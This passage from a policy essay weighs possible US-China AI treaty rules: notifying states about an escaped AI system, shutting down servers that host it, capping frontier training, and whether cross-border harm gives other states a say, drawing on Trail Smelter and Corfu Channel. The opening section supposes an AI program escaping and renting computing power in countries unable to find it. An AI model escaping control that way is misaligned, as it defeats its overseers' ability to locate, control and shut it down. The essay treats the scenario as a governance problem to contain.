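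China's own doctrine of cyber sovereignty says a state must not knowingly let its territory be used to harm others, which would support a notification rule. If a foreign government used such a rule to report that an escaped AI system was running on servers in Shanghai, Chinese officials could no longer claim they did not know.

China would probably accept a duty to shut down servers on its own territory that were running an escaped AI program. It would almost certainly refuse to let another government disable those servers remotely because it thought China was acting too slowly. An escaped program could also rent computing power in a poorer country that had no specialists able to find it, so poorer countries would need a right to request help as well as a duty to act. Afterwards, investigators would want server logs to confirm that no copies remained. Because of China's data and secrecy laws,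 a treaty would have to settle access to those logs in advance.

### A cap on training and the calls to slow down

A cap on training frontier models would limit what China most wants to keep developing. It would also need the most intrusive checks of the six.

In September 2026, prominent American figures in technology and politics called for stricter AI regulation, as ChinaTechNews noted, and some wanted companies to slow down. Xi's nearest public response came at the White House on 24 September. Xinhua's official account, *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026), reports him saying that the two countries compete in AI but "have even more reasons to cooperate". He said they should use their strengths in AI "rather than guarding against each other" and "work together to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". He also asked for human control over the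 technology.

In that account, Xi neither offers to slow down nor asks the United States to, but he does not refuse a cap either. His remark about guarding against each other sounds more like a complaint about American restrictions than openness to new limits. A freeze would also be a bad deal for a country that is behind. According to The Straits Times, Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in chips, though he has an obvious interest in saying so. Asia Times reports that some Chinese commentators expect tighter American controls to push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency.

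The American government is at least as far from accepting a cap as China is. According to VOA, Trump told the Shenzhen summit of Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Three days before he met Xi there, his Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese users rent in overseas data centres. China might want easier access to chips in return for a cap, but Singer rejects any deal that trades chips for safety commitments.

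### Does harm across borders give other states a say?

A government could resist several of these rules by calling its AI laboratories a domestic affair. The main reply is that an activity is no longer purely domestic when it can cause serious harm abroad. Singer writes that a model from San Francisco or Shenzhen can help someone "cause catastrophic harm anywhere". People in Peru or Senegal could die in an epidemic started with the help of a model their governments had no say over.

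International law has long recognised a milder version of this argument. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration (concluded in 1941), a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a Canadian smelter that damaged land in Washington state. In the *Corfu Channel* case, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after mines in its waters damaged two British warships and killed sailors, finding that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned approaching ships.

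These cases support some of the six rules better than others. *Corfu Channel* is a close precedent for a duty to warn, and would also help justify stopping a known escaped system. It gives much less support to a cap on training, because the danger there is a forecast that experts dispute. The *Trail Smelter* tribunal required serious consequences and clear and convincing evidence, and a government that wanted to stop a training run in advance could rarely offer such evidence.

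The opposing argument is that powerful countries would decide which dangers count and then use them to justify interfering in other countries. They have done this before. The United States and Britain justified their 2003 invasion of Iraq largely by weapons of mass destruction that investigators never found. In 2011, China let the Security Council authorise force to protect civilians in Libya, then complained that NATO had gone further and helped to overthrow the government. According to Asia Times, suspicious Chinese commentators have already claimed that Washington wanted AI safety talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the advantage in AI.

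China could misuse the argument too, for example by calling a foreign chatbot's answers about its leaders a cross-border harm.

The fear of abuse is well founded and is a reason not to let one government act as judge, but it does not make a dangerous model a purely domestic matter. In *Corfu Channel*, the Court held Albania responsible for the mines but still denied Britain a right to collect evidence in Albanian waters. Other states could likewise have a right to be warned about a dangerous AI model and to demand an explanation, without a right to enter a laboratory or shut down its computers. A treaty that went further would need a short list of harms and a standard of evidence, and developing countries would want votes in the body that applied them.
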